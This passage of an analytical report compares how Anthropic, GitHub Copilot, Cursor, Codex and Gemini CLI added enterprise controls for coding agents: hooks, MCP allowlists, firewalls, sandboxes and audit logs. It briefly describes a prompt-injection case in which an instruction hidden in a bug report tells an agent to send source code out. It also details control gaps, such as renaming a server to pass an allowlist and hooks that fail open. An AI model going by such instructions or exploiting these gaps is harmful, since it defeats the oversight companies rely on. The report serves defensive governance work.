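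After sustained failures, Anthropic stops contacting the server and applies the chosen mode to every request it would have inspected. Ten minutes later, it starts testing whether the server has recovered, and resumes the checks if it has. In the meantime, it logs the interruption as a single event and doesn't log each request that passed. Because the log entry depends on the Compliance API, a customer that hasn't enabled the API gets only a notification.

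### Limits of the hooks

The check can't read images, so a screenshot of a confidential document passes even though its text might be blocked. The server can refuse a prompt but can't remove a card number from it and let the rest through. The hooks don't cover the Claude Platform, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, a gap that partly overlaps with the one in the session records. They also skip model calls that Anthropic's hosted services make for themselves, including the automated reviews of proposed code changes on GitHub.

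When an MCP server runs on the user's own machine, the customer's server can refuse a tool call in advance, but it receives the result only when Claude Code sends it back, after the tool has acted.

The hooks can block sensitive data "before it reaches Claude", as Anthropic says, but the prompt has already reached Anthropic's systems when the check begins. In the chat app, blocked messages also stay in the stored conversation. A company that must keep certain data off Anthropic's systems still needs a control on employees' devices.

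Customers can also use the hooks to keep records, by having their server save each conversation and always return "allow". From 5 August, they could collect Cowork sessions on their own systems this way. The archive would be incomplete, because Anthropic does not send Claude's final answer for checking. That answer reaches the server only if the user continues the conversation.

### The security center

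Anthropic released a beta of its security center for Enterprise customers on the same November day. Digital Matters describes a page where an organisation's owners can compare their settings for chat, Cowork and Claude Code with Anthropic's recommended ones. Each setting has a status such as "Passed" or "Failed". This could help with features that are on by default, since owners no longer have to know where each setting is to check it.

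The page can't change anything, so it is a report on controls rather than an admin control. It also can't read Claude Code's managed settings or anything a company delivers through device management. For these settings, the page shows "Check manually", and an owner can then attest that they are in place.

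## GitHub Copilot: one agent released with controls, another without, and a third outside existing rules

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, sells several agents under the name Copilot, and they launched with very different controls. Agent mode in the code editor was available for seven months before an organisation could turn it off for its members' accounts. The cloud agent was off by default for organisations and had restricted internet access. Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal, also needed an administrator's approval, but once enabled, it didn't follow the organisation's existing rules about MCP servers.

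| Agent | Release counted from | Organisation's switch at that time | Later control | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent mode in VS Code | Stable release, 3 April 2025 | Only on managed devices | Account-level switch, 3 November 2025 | 214 days |
| Cloud agent | Preview, by 21 May 2025 | Yes, off by default | Organisation-wide firewall rules, April 2026 | At least 315 days |
| Copilot CLI | General availability, 25 February 2026 | Yes, off by default | MCP allowlist, 23 March 2026 | 26 days |

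The cloud agent has the longest lag here, although GitHub released it with the most restrictions. The control that came late only let organisations overrule the people in charge of individual code repositories, and lacking it matters much less than having no switch at all. The number of days is therefore not very informative without knowing what customers could already do.

### Agent mode in the code editor

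Agent mode lets Copilot work as a coding agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. GitHub began releasing the mode on 3 April 2025 in VS Code 1.99, along with support for MCP servers (GitHub, 2025). At first, users had to turn on a setting to use it. Four days later, Nikolic (2025) announced in *Agent mode* that the VS Code team would turn the mode on for everyone over the following weeks. By 17 June, it was also on by default in Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger programming environment (GitHub, *Agent mode is now generally available with MCP tools support*, 2025).

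Organisations set most Copilot policies on GitHub's website, and the policies apply to a member's account on any computer. GitHub did not add one for agent mode until 3 November, 214 days after the stable release in VS Code and 139 days after the Visual Studio announcement. It set the new policy to "Enabled" to prevent disruption, so nothing changed until an administrator acted. This was reasonable, since many developers would otherwise have lost a tool they had been using for months. But once people depend on a feature, the vendor has a good reason to leave it on, so adding a control late can have a lasting effect.

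Companies that managed their employees' computers had another option, which arrived at the same time as the agent. A mid-2025 copy of VS Code's *Enterprise support* lists a device policy called `ChatAgentMode`, available since version 1.99. Administrators could deliver it through Windows Group Policy or an Apple configuration profile, and it overrode the developer's own setting. The same version added device policies for MCP servers and for automatic approval of the agent's tools.

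The device policies could not cover a contractor's own laptop, and the same documentation said that configuration profiles for Linux were not on the roadmap. VS Code added Linux policies in version 1.106. Version 1.102 was current in mid-July 2025, so at one release a month, 1.106 would have arrived around November. Companies with Linux machines therefore probably waited about as long for the device policy as for the account-level one.

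The device policy, `ChatAgentMode`, now doesn't block every agent in VS Code. VS Code offers several harnesses, the programs that run an agent's loop of model calls and tools. According to the November 2026 version of VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, the policy removes the Agent option from one menu, but developers can still start sessions with some newer harnesses, including Copilot's own. A company that set the policy in 2025 and hasn't checked it since may be running agents it believes it has blocked.

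Visual Studio has its own device policy, "Disable Agent Mode". If that policy existed by June 2025, the 139-day figure also overstates the delay for companies with managed Windows machines.

GitHub handled MCP in VS Code more cautiously. During the preview, an account-level policy for preview features controlled access to it. On 14 July, the day MCP left preview, GitHub's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) support in VS Code is generally available* (2025) announced a dedicated policy, off by default. GitHub could therefore control a feature of the same editor through members' accounts well before November, so a technical obstacle is unlikely to explain the whole delay to the agent mode switch.

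### The cloud agent

The cloud agent, which GitHub first called the coding agent, runs on GitHub's servers, not the developer's computer. A developer assigns it a task, and it prepares a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before accepting. GitHub launched the preview in May 2025 for its Enterprise plan and Pro+, a plan for individuals (GitHub, 2025).

The Copilot agent had several restrictions from the start. *GitHub introduces Copilot AI agent* (Bushell-Embling, 2025) reported on 21 May that a person had to approve any automated build and deployment workflows before they ran. Existing rules protecting important code branches also applied to the agent. TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps* described the agent's guardrails as strict by default, including a limit on where it could push code.

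GitHub stated in its preview documentation that the agent and third-party MCP servers were off by default for anyone with a licence from an organisation. An enterprise could enable them for everyone, forbid them, or let each of its organisations decide.

GitHub loosened a related default within about a month. On 19 June 2025, it made the agent available by default in all repositories for users with access to it, though owners could opt out. An administrator who wanted to try the agent on one project therefore had to exclude the others.

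The policy also did not cover people who paid for their own Pro+ subscription. If they had access to a company's repositories, they could use the agent there even if the company had blocked it for its own licence holders. GitHub offered a separate setting that closed this gap by blocking the agent in all of an enterprise's repositories, regardless of who paid for Copilot.

#### Who could change the firewall

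The firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach. An attacker might hide an instruction in a bug report telling the agent to send the company's source code to an outside server. If the agent follows the instruction, the firewall can still block the transfer.

In July 2025, GitHub released a settings page that made the firewall easier to control in each repository. Administrators could add permitted addresses, replace GitHub's recommended list with a stricter one, or turn the firewall off. When the firewall blocked a request, Copilot added a warning to the pull request.

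Until April 2026, organisation administrators could not set these firewall rules centrally, and a repository administrator could turn off the firewall for their repository without the organisation's consent. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* then announced that organisation administrators could turn the firewall on for every repository and stop repository administrators from adding addresses. The new settings still left these choices to each repository's administrators by default, so organisations had to change the defaults to benefit.

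A month earlier, GitHub had released an API that let other software manage which repositories the agent could use. Owners could already change these settings on the website, according to GitHub's *Manage Copilot coding agent repository access via the API*. The API would save a company with thousands of repositories a lot of work, but it gave owners no new power over the agent, so counting it as a late control would be misleading.

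### Records of what the agents did

GitHub released its agent control plane, a set of pages where enterprises manage and monitor agents, as a public preview in October 2025. GitHub's *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview* also announced audit log fields that identify an action as an agent's and name the person it was acting for. When Copilot opened a pull request, an investigator could now find out who had asked for it. GitHub also added an event that records when an agent's session starts, finishes or fails.

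These records came at least 133 days after the cloud agent's preview. The delay probably hindered investigators less than the missing Cowork records at Anthropic, because they could still examine the cloud agent's proposed changes from those months in GitHub pull requests. But a pull request doesn't necessarily show which files the agent read or what it tried first.

The control plane became generally available in February 2026. GitHub promised "full visibility into what your agents are up to" in *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available*. This was an exaggeration, because the new session event does not contain the agent's commands and the control plane's session list covers only the last 24 hours. GitHub also said it still had to extend session coverage to clients such as VS Code and Copilot CLI.

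In September, GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* still defined agent sessions as work by the cloud agent or a custom agent, which is a version of the cloud agent with its own instructions and tools. A company that needs to keep the audit events longer can stream them to its own storage. For agents on employees' computers, the company can collect telemetry instead.

GitHub later let administrators configure that telemetry centrally. The setting was not in the first list of managed options on 1 July 2026, 126 days after Copilot CLI became generally available, but GitHub had added it by November. Administrators can record the user's identity without prompts or answers, or collect commands and tool results as well. All of these are off by default, so turning on telemetry alone does not record who ran a command.

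### Copilot CLI and the policies that did not apply

Copilot CLI entered public preview in September 2025 and became generally available on 25 February 2026. According to GitHub (2026), the agent could either ask for approval before every action or work without it. On organisation plans, an administrator had to enable the agent first. Administrators could also control which models it used, and customers could write hooks to block tool calls.

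However, enabling the CLI let developers use an agent that didn't follow all of their company's Copilot policies. A copy of GitHub's *为企业管理 Copilot CLI* stored on 30 April 2026, whose title means "Administering Copilot CLI for your enterprise", lists four exceptions:

- policies on MCP servers, including the allowlist
- policies for specific code editors
- content exclusions, which keep Copilot away from chosen files
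- restrictions on models that developers connect themselves

If a company had allowed only one MCP server in VS Code, for its internal ticket system, a developer could have opened a terminal in the same project and connected Copilot CLI to any other server. The administrator's page would still have shown the rule as active.

The MCP gap lasted 26 days from general availability, or at least 174 from the preview, which is shorter than the April copy suggests. It ended on 23 March, when GitHub (2026) released version 1.0.11 of the CLI. The release notes, reproduced in *npm @github/copilot 1.0.11* (2026), state that the organisation policy for third-party MCP servers "is now enforced for all users". GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* also gives 1.0.11 as the first CLI version that supports the allowlist.

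The April copy came from the Chinese-language address of GitHub's documentation, so the English page may have been correct sooner. That copy alone would suggest a lag of at least 64 days from general availability instead of 26. By August, GitHub had moved MCP policies to the list of controls that apply in *Administering Copilot CLI for your enterprise*.

In August, at least 157 days after the CLI became generally available, content exclusions still did not apply to it. A company that had blocked Copilot from using a file of customer records in VS Code could not rely on the same rule in the terminal. Enterprise policies also did not control developers' use of their own API keys for outside models.

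The editor and the CLI also differed in their controls over approval prompts. VS Code had a device policy against automatic approval from version 1.99. For the CLI, a managed setting to stop developers bypassing the prompts was available by 17 June 2026, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). That was 112 days after the CLI became generally available. Until the setting arrived, a company that wanted a person to approve every command could leave the CLI off, but it couldn't allow the CLI and enforce the prompts through this setting.

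### The MCP allowlist, one client at a time

GitHub's first allowlist relied on an MCP registry, a catalogue of servers. A company hosts its own registry, and its administrator gives GitHub the address and chooses one of two policies. "Allow all" displays the catalogue as a recommendation, while "Registry only" blocks every server that isn't in it.

| Date | Where GitHub enforced the allowlist | Days since MCP reached VS Code Stable |
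|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | VS Code Insiders, the test version | 162 |
| 28 October 2025 | Test versions for JetBrains, Eclipse and Xcode | 208 |
| 18 November 2025 | VS Code Stable, the ordinary version | 229 |
| 23 March 2026 | Copilot CLI | 354 |
| August 2026 | VS Code, Copilot CLI and the Copilot app, through managed settings | At least 485 |

The last column measures how long it took to extend the control after MCP's first stable release. It isn't each client's own lag, because the CLI, for example, did not exist in April 2025.

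GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) promised that VS Code Stable and Visual Studio would enforce the allowlist in October. Until then, VS Code Stable showed developers the approved servers but let them run any others. GitHub described the staged release as a way to test the list without interrupting most developers. *MCP registry and allowlist controls for Copilot in JetBrains, Eclipse, and Xcode* (2025) later announced the controls for test versions of those clients.

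VS Code Stable began enforcing the allowlist policy on 18 November, but GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) states that Visual Studio still ran every server regardless of the policy. A company with developers on both editors would have had its policy enforced only in VS Code.

#### Approving a name or a program

Developers could also easily evade the allowlist for servers running on their own computers, because the early version compared only a server's name or ID with the registry. If the company had approved a server called "playwright", a tool for testing websites, a developer could run a different command under that name and still pass the check.

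GitHub had promised to fix this in October 2025 by comparing the command, its arguments and its environment variables, but the fix never reached the registry method. In its May 2026 documentation, GitHub suggested that customers who wanted the highest security turn MCP off until strict enforcement was available. By September, GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* described the registry method as "not prioritized for development" and recommended managed settings instead.

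The new method became generally available in August 2026 with GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*. An administrator can write rules like these:

```json
{
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.example.com/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["npx", "@playwright/mcp@latest"] }
  ],
  "deniedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.example.com/blocked" }
  ]
}
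```

The first rule permits remote servers at one web address, and the second permits a single local command with exactly these arguments. The last rule blocks one remote server that the first would otherwise permit. Renaming a server no longer gets around the rules, because the client checks the address it connects to or the command it runs. Administrators can still write rules that match names, but GitHub warns that these are a convenience, not a security control.

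Even if a rule requires an exact command, the code that command runs can change. In the example, `latest` makes the computer fetch the newest version of the program. A company that wants to approve particular code has to name a fixed version and be able to trust its source.

The August lists closely match what a customer had requested on GitHub's public issue tracker. The issue, *Feature Request*, describes a "governance and security gap" because employees could send data to tools nobody had vetted. The customer wanted a company-wide default with exceptions for particular teams, such as letting only testers use Playwright, and GitHub's new lists allow such exceptions. The issue probably predates the registry allowlist, because the customer complained that no central control existed, but it is undated, so we don't know how long the customer waited.

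### When the client cannot fetch the policy

The registry allowlist depends on the client fetching the organisation's policy from GitHub. In April 2026, marcusng8 reported in *Custom MCP servers are blocked by policy* that this lookup had failed in Copilot CLI 1.0.15 on a personal paid account not tied to an employer. The CLI requested a registry policy from GitHub, received a 404 ("not found") error, and blocked all the MCP servers the user had added, including those for a database and a web browser.

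The log included the reason: "Non-default MCP servers will be blocked until the policy can be fetched." The CLI was failing closed, as a company with strict rules would want. But this user had no company policy to enforce, and neither logging in again nor restarting the computer helped. The report also shows that the CLI was enforcing the registry policy by early April, regardless of what was in the documentation stored later that month.

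VS Code, by contrast, does not restrict MCP servers under the same registry policy if it has never received the policy and its first attempt to fetch it fails. Since version 1.145, it has kept the last known restriction when a later attempt fails. A new employee with a poor connection could therefore run a forbidden server in VS Code. In the CLI, a private customer could lose access to permitted servers. VS Code's documentation recommends the MCP device policy for restrictions that must work from the first start.

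The August lists fail closed when their configuration is malformed or the client can't verify it. Administrators can also require clients to download centrally delivered settings at every start, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*. If the download fails, the CLI and the Copilot app restrict the affected operations, and VS Code blocks its Copilot features. With this requirement on, developers need a network connection to start work. Administrators must set it through a file or device management for it to apply on a machine's first start, because the client hasn't yet received any central settings.

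Hooks are still an exception. According to VS Code's documentation, even the hooks that administrators deliver let an action continue if they time out.

### Bringing every client under managed settings

GitHub made its managed settings file generally available on 1 July 2026. An administrator saves `managed-settings.json` in a private repository, and each client fetches it when a member signs in and refreshes it hourly. At release, the file worked only in VS Code and Copilot CLI, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). Administrators could use it to require or block plugins, restrict plugin sources, set a default model and stop developers bypassing approval prompts.

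On 27 July, GitHub (2026) extended the file to the Copilot app and the cloud agent, writing that "any client that sits outside your policy is a gap." A smaller gap remained because the cloud agent followed only the settings that applied to it, such as those for plugins. On 8 September, GitHub (2026) began a preview of managed sandbox rules that let administrators limit the files and networks the agent could reach in JetBrains code editors.

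Whether some controls applied still depended on where an agent ran or how a developer had configured it. By November, the MCP lists applied to servers configured in a cloud agent's user and repository settings, but not to those in a repository's custom agent profiles. GitHub advised using the firewall to block the addresses those servers needed. The older registry allowlist did not cover cloud agents.

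Companies can also deliver the settings through device management or as a file on each machine. For most settings, device management takes precedence over the central file, but a rule that forbids an operation applies regardless of its source. An administrator who adds a rule in one place is therefore less likely than in Claude Code to cancel restrictions set in another.

#### Turning off agents that cannot follow the rules

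VS Code can also run Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex as agents, with their own harnesses. These agents cannot enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code turns both off by default when any such settings apply. This strict default keeps the agents from running outside a company's settings, but a company that only wanted to collect telemetry could lose two agents its developers were using.

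Since version 1.147, administrators have been able to make an explicit exception for either agent through device management or a file. Sessions in a permitted agent run without Copilot's managed limits on permissions, MCP servers, plugins and sandboxing, because those controls don't work in either agent.

Turning off Copilot's cloud agent does not turn off the versions of Claude and Codex that run on GitHub's website, so a company that wants no cloud agents has to set a policy for each type.

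#### A new switch for the Copilot app

The Copilot app, a separate client for running and supervising agents, entered technical preview by early June 2026. GitHub listed it as generally available by 1 July, at least 26 days before it gained managed settings. Until then, its only on/off control was the organisation's setting for Copilot CLI, which had to be enabled for the app to work.

By August, GitHub had given the app its own policy because customers wanted to manage it separately from the CLI. The policy was set to "Enabled everywhere" by default, and GitHub told administrators that they didn't need to do anything for developers to start using the app. The announcement included no exception for companies that had turned the CLI off. If the default applied to them too, their developers gained access to an app that had previously been blocked.

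## Cursor: hooks, sandbox rules and an audit log of administrators

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, added several of its main controls for organisations in a single release. Version 2.0 came out on 29 October 2025 with team-wide sandbox rules, central distribution of hooks and an audit log. By then the agent had been able to use the terminal for 339 days. The audit log did little about those commands, because it recorded changes to accounts and settings and left out what the agents did. (SpaceX has since bought Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by December 2026.)

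### From Yolo Mode to version 2.0

The agent first appeared on 24 November 2024 as an early version that could use the terminal (Cursor, *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages*, 2024). On 17 December, Cursor (2024) added "Yolo Mode", which let the agent run commands automatically. Cloud agents, which work on remote computers, entered preview on 10 May 2025 as Background Agent (Cursor, *Simplified Pricing, Background Agent and Refreshed Inline Edit*, 2025). They became generally available on 4 June, the date Cursor Fan's *Cursor 1.0* (2025) gives for version 1.0.

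Cursor added hooks and the command sandbox in version 1.7, described in its release notes, *Agent Autocomplete, Hooks, and Team Rules*. The notes are undated, but AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.7 adds prompt autocomplete, agent Hooks, team rules, shareable deeplinks* (2025) covered them in October. The date of version 2.0 comes from Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025).

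| Control | Date | Counted from | Lag | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central MCP settings | 0.49, by 10 May 2025 | MCP support, after 17 December 2024 | Under 144 days | Unclear at release |
| Central switch for automatic commands | By about 30 July 2025 | Yolo Mode | About 225 days or less | Enterprise |
| Hooks (beta) | 1.7, by October 2025 | First agent | About 10 months | Teams and Enterprise |
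| Team-wide sandbox rules | 2.0, 29 October 2025 | Yolo Mode | 316 days | Enterprise |
| Central distribution of hooks | 2.0, 29 October 2025 | First agent | 339 days | Enterprise |
| Export of cloud agents' conversations | By 23 September 2026 | Cloud agent preview | At most 501 days | Enterprise |

For the sandbox rules, the 316-day lag from Yolo Mode is a better measure than the lag from the sandbox itself, because the sandbox is a restriction on automatic commands, which companies had been dealing with since Yolo Mode. The lag from the sandbox's general availability on Macs is zero, since version 2.0 introduced both.

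A cruder control was available earlier. In *Auto-Run Org-Wide settings do not save*, an administrator describes a dashboard switch for turning off automatic commands across an organisation. The administrator was using a version built on 30 July 2025, so the switch existed by then or shortly afterwards. When this customer turned automatic commands off, Cursor's server accepted the change, but the page reloaded with them still on.

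Even when the switch worked, it was too coarse for one Enterprise customer, who complained in *Team Admin specified auto-run whitelist* that the agent kept stopping to wait for approvals and asked for a central list of safe commands. By June 2026, when Tech Dev Notes (2026) copied the dashboard documentation, administrators could control which commands ran automatically.

Cursor was quicker to announce controls for MCP. The Cursor notes for version 0.45 list MCP support alongside "team-configurable blocklists" but don't specify what the lists could block. Cursor then announced global MCP settings for administrators in version 0.49. In *Admin MCP configuration*, a customer on the Business plan reported being unable to find them in the dashboard. The later MCP allowlist, described in Cursor's *Model and Integration Management*, is available only on the Enterprise plan.

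### Making a hook compulsory

Cursor's hooks work much like Claude Code's and also fail open by default, though customers can change this with the `failClosed` option. Developers can remove any hook kept in their home folder or in a project's files.

An administrator can distribute a hook centrally by writing it in Cursor's web dashboard and choosing which operating systems it applies to. Cursor delivers it when members log in and synchronises it every 30 minutes, according to Cursor's *Hooks*. If hooks return conflicting answers, the company's takes priority over the project's, and the project's over the user's. For example, if the company's hook returns "deny" when the agent tries to delete an old build folder, a developer's own hook can't override it with "allow".

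Read literally, the same rule could also weaken a restriction. A company hook that only keeps records might answer "allow" to everything, which would override a stricter hook in a project. A company that distributes a logging hook should test whether this happens.

Hook distribution has been unreliable for some customers. In *Enterprise-managed hooks not showing*, an administrator using a February 2026 version created two hooks in the dashboard and couldn't find them on a Mac, even after restarting. This was partly because they had looked in the folder for hooks installed through device management, which Cursor keeps separate. But the person who replied also acknowledged known problems with company hooks failing to appear.

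#### What still depends on the laptop

Elastic, which sells search and security software, had given hundreds of developers an agent before realising that it had "no record" of what the agent did. According to Elastic's *13 million tool calls*, the company wrote a logging script and used Cursor's hooks to run it. In about two months it collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. Elastic found over 300 MCP servers in the records, 86% of them used by only one or two people. It had previously known only about the servers that people remembered to mention.

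Elastic also found several ways for a hook to be installed and do nothing. Cursor silently skipped a script if its path contained a space. Hooks installed through device management stayed inactive until the developer restarted Cursor, so the deployment looked successful while no records arrived. (Cursor's current documentation says it reloads hook files automatically.)

Central distribution helped Elastic reach Linux machines that its device management didn't cover. But the dashboard sent only the command, without the script it was supposed to run, so Elastic put a compressed copy of the whole script in the command.

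A developer with administrator rights on their laptop can still remove the hook configuration or edit the script. Elastic treats it as a warning sign when a machine remains active but stops sending events. This check won't catch someone who logs in to Cursor with a personal account, because central distribution reaches only accounts in the company's Enterprise organisation.

#### Hooks in the terminal and the cloud

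Cursor's terminal client didn't support centrally distributed hooks until early 2026, according to the release notes in Cursor's *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*. A company that relied on a hook to block commands in the editor therefore lacked that protection in the terminal for the first few months.

A reply in *Project-level hooks and root-level hooks no longer work in Cloud Agents* confirmed a bug that made cloud agents ignore hooks that worked locally. The suggested workaround was to run the agent on the developer's own computer. In May 2026 or later, bot-jamesschulz reported in *Cursor Cloud agents do not run 'afterAgentResponse' or 'stop' hooks* that hooks on tool calls worked, but those that should have run when the agent answered or finished did not. Cursor reproduced this narrower fault.

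By November, Cursor listed both missing types as supported. However, hooks don't run during the read-only turns that begin some cloud sessions. The agent can't damage files at that stage, but companies also can't use hooks to check what it reads.

### Who appears in the audit log

Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, the release notes for version 2.0, describes the audit log as a record of "admin events". The log covered user access, changes to settings, edits to team rules, and the addition or removal of members. If a developer signed in, an administrator loosened the rules on automatic commands, and an agent then deleted the wrong folder, the log would show the sign-in and the changed setting but not the deletion.

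That is still useful, because an investigator can find out who weakened a control. But the events listed in a May 2026 copy of Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* also omit changes to centrally distributed hooks. If the list was complete, an administrator could have deleted a security hook without leaving an entry in the log. The November version lists an event for these changes, which records the text of the script.

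Cursor disclosed the main omission in May, stating that it did not log agents' responses or generated code, and recommended that customers use hooks to record prompts and code. In *Platform-level audit trail for agent tool call proposals and user approval decisions*, a customer asked Cursor to record each action an agent proposed, which model proposed it, and whether the user approved it. An investigator would need the approval record to tell a careless approval from an action that nobody had reviewed.

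A company comparing products in October 2025 could therefore have asked whether Cursor had an audit log, correctly been told that it did, and bought a product with no central record of its agents' commands. A better question is where a particular action, such as a deletion by an agent in the editor, would be recorded.

### Records of agents arrive in pieces

During 2026, Cursor added records of what agents did, mostly outside the audit log. vibecodehq (2026) lists audit logging among the features of the cloud agents' new development environments, released in May with version 3.4. The May copy of Cursor's compliance page lists no events for these environments, so either the records were kept elsewhere or the page was out of date.

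The later dates come from Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs*, which tracks changes to the documentation, so some of the features may be older.

- On 7 August, Cursor documented a beta that exported usage data and logs to a customer's own collector. It dropped the beta label on 26 August.
- On 1 September it documented Grok Bot, a persistent bot that works on a cloud computer with a browser and terminal.
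- On 15 September it listed what the bot's "Action Recording" captured, including shell commands, MCP calls and pages visited.
- On 21 September it added more Grok Bot events to the documentation of the audit log.
- On 23 September it documented an optional export of prompts and answers from cloud agents and Grok Bot.

Grok Bot's records followed its documentation by two or three weeks at most. Records of the cloud agents' conversations became available up to 501 days after the agents' preview, or 476 days after general availability. Cursor had apparently become faster at providing records for a new agent, although by September it also had an export system it could reuse.

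A company still has to look in several places. The November version of Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* divides the records roughly like this:

| Event | Where the company can find it |
|---|---|
| An administrator changes a network rule | Audit log |
| A cloud agent's run loads stored passwords or keys | Audit log, as a count without the values |
| A cloud agent answers a prompt | Telemetry export, if the company opts in |
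| Grok Bot runs a shell command | Telemetry export, with Action Recording on |
| The agent in the editor runs `rm -rf /tmp/build` | The company's own hook |

The last row covers the oldest of these abilities. Almost two years after Cursor's agent first used a terminal, companies still needed a hook to collect the text of each command run in the editor.

### Controls on the most expensive plan

Most of the ways to enforce a policy require the Enterprise plan, according to Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening*. The cheaper Teams plan includes local hooks, single sign-on and an organisation-wide privacy setting, but not central distribution or the audit log. As of November 2026, neither had a release date for Teams customers, so the lags of 316 and 339 days apply only to Enterprise customers.

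In *How do I disable Agents for a Team*, MacDonald asked how to stop a team from using agents and from running anything a developer hadn't vetted. Cursor replied that each developer could choose to approve every command, but only Enterprise administrators could enforce that choice. When MacDonald objected that small and medium-sized firms also needed such controls, the reply was "Noted and understood!"

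Smaller customers can build some of this themselves. codenote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Cursor Teams Without Upgrading to Enterprise* recommends hooks that send prompts, commands and MCP calls to the company's own server. A firm can install the hooks on every machine with device management software. Cursor's security guide lists that method as an Enterprise feature, though, so a Teams customer should test it before relying on it. codenote also considered routing requests through a proxy that keeps copies, but Cursor's agent mode bypasses it.

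Elastic built its own record even though it had the Enterprise plan. The more expensive plan made the hook easier to distribute, but Elastic still had to write the script, store the data and decide who could read it. A small firm has to do the same work with fewer people.

The plans also differ in their defaults. On 6 October 2026 Cursor released Remote Control, which lets people send instructions from a phone to agents running on their computers. Cursor turned it on for everyone except Enterprise organisations, whose administrators got a setting to control it the same day, according to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes* (2026). The announcement mentions no equivalent setting for Teams.

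### Finer rules for networks, models and departments

Cursor 2.0 let Enterprise administrators set network access for the sandbox. In early 2026, Cursor let users specify which domains sandboxed commands could reach, and in the same release gave Enterprise administrators allowlists and denylists they could enforce.

That release also removed a setting that protected dotfiles, the hidden files where many programs keep their configuration. Cursor said the setting had caused unexpected approval prompts. The release loosened one restriction and made another more precise, as happened with GitHub's cloud agent.

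In spring 2026 Cursor let Enterprise customers block new model providers or model versions by default. This avoids a lag for new models because the restriction is in place before they are released. It doesn't block new features that use a model the customer has already approved.

A large company could still have trouble applying different rules to different departments. Digital Applied (2026) reports that such customers managed loosely related team accounts until 3 June, when Cursor made its Organizations layer generally available to Enterprise. Each team could then have its own security settings under one company-wide account. Like GitHub's API for repository access, Organizations made existing controls easier to use at scale, so counting the 556 days from the first agent to this release overstates the delay.

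The new layer also makes some mistakes easier. Cursor combines the model access permissions of a team and its groups, and applies the most permissive setting. Adding a strict group to a permissive team therefore restricts nobody. To restrict access, an administrator has to make the strict rule the team's default and use groups for exceptions.

### Live apps and their controls on the same day

On 5 November 2026 Cursor released live apps, a feature that lets a cloud agent build a web app, set up its database and sign-in, and put it online. An employee who has never run a server can now publish an app this way, and a mistake could expose the company's data to more people than intended.

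Cursor announced the controls in the same post, now collected under its *Voice Chat with Agents*. Before an app goes live, automated checks and an agent look for common faults, such as passwords left in the app's files. Administrators can see every app and stored secret on their team, add their own rules to the review, approve an app that the review has blocked, and take any app offline. Cursor offers live apps on all paid plans with cloud agents enabled, and its announcement doesn't limit these controls to the Enterprise plan.

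Cursor released the controls on the same day as the capability. The built-in checks are Cursor's own safeguard, while the added rules and the power to take an app offline are admin controls. The announcement doesn't mention a way to require an administrator's approval for every app or to turn off only live apps. A company that wants no live apps can presumably turn off cloud agents, but it would lose everything else those agents do.

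Cursor's audit log may also not record when someone publishes an app or takes one offline. Cursor's November list of audit events includes neither action, although the list could be a few days older than the feature. An administrator can see which apps are online now, but might not be able to tell from the log who published an app that is no longer online.

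## OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI: what was present at launch and what was added

Cursor's agent could run commands automatically for ten months before companies got team-wide sandbox rules. By contrast, when OpenAI released Codex CLI, its open-source terminal agent, on 16 April 2025, the mode that ran commands without asking also sandboxed them, at least on Macs. Google's Gemini CLI, another open-source terminal agent, also had a sandbox when it launched on 25 June 2025.

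Both companies took much longer with hooks. Google turned them on by default about seven months after launch, and OpenAI added its first experimental ones after almost eleven months. Both products had early controls for containment, which limits what a command can do to a computer, but added parts of governance, the rules and records an organisation imposes on its members, later.

### Restrictions in the first releases

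Codex CLI began with three approval modes:

| Mode | Editing files | Running commands |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest (default) | Asks first | Asks first |
| Auto Edit | Without asking | Asks first |
| Full Auto | Without asking | Without asking, in a sandbox with no network access |

On a Mac, the Full Auto sandbox let commands write only to the project folder and a few other places, such as temporary folders. On Linux, Codex CLI had no built-in sandbox at first. OpenAI recommended that Linux users run the whole agent in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and network rules, which they had to set up themselves.

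Gemini CLI also asked before it edited files or ran commands. Its sandbox was off by default but turned on automatically in "yolo" mode, which skips the approval prompts. On Macs, the default sandbox limited where commands could write but left the network open. It could stop an agent from damaging files elsewhere on the machine, but not from sending the project's code over the internet.

None of this was an admin control, because developers could pick another mode or turn the sandbox off. OpenAI later made the sandbox part of ordinary use. By March 2026, its documentation listed `workspace-write` as the default mode for the Codex app, terminal client and editor extension, with network access off unless the user enabled it.

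### How an operating system confines a command

A program can't write to a disk or open a network connection on its own. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks whether the user running the program has permission. An agent's commands normally run with all the developer's permissions. A sandbox adds a second, narrower set of rules:

1. The model proposes a command, such as one that runs the project's tests.
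2. The client starts a new process for the command and has the kernel attach rules to it, for example "write only inside the project folder" and "no network".
3. Any program that the command starts inherits the rules, and none of them can remove the rules.
4. If one of these programs tries to change a file in the user's home folder, the kernel refuses and the program gets an error.
5. The client passes the error to the model, which can try something else or ask the user to approve running the command outside the sandbox.

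The kernel checks the action itself rather than matching the command's text against a rule, so it blocks a connection whether `curl` or a Python script opens it.

But the sandbox doesn't distinguish useful actions from harmful ones. If temporary folders are writable, the agent can still delete the old build folder with `rm -rf /tmp/build`, and it can also delete the whole project. Even when commands have no network access, data leaves the laptop because the agent sends their output to the model on the vendor's servers.

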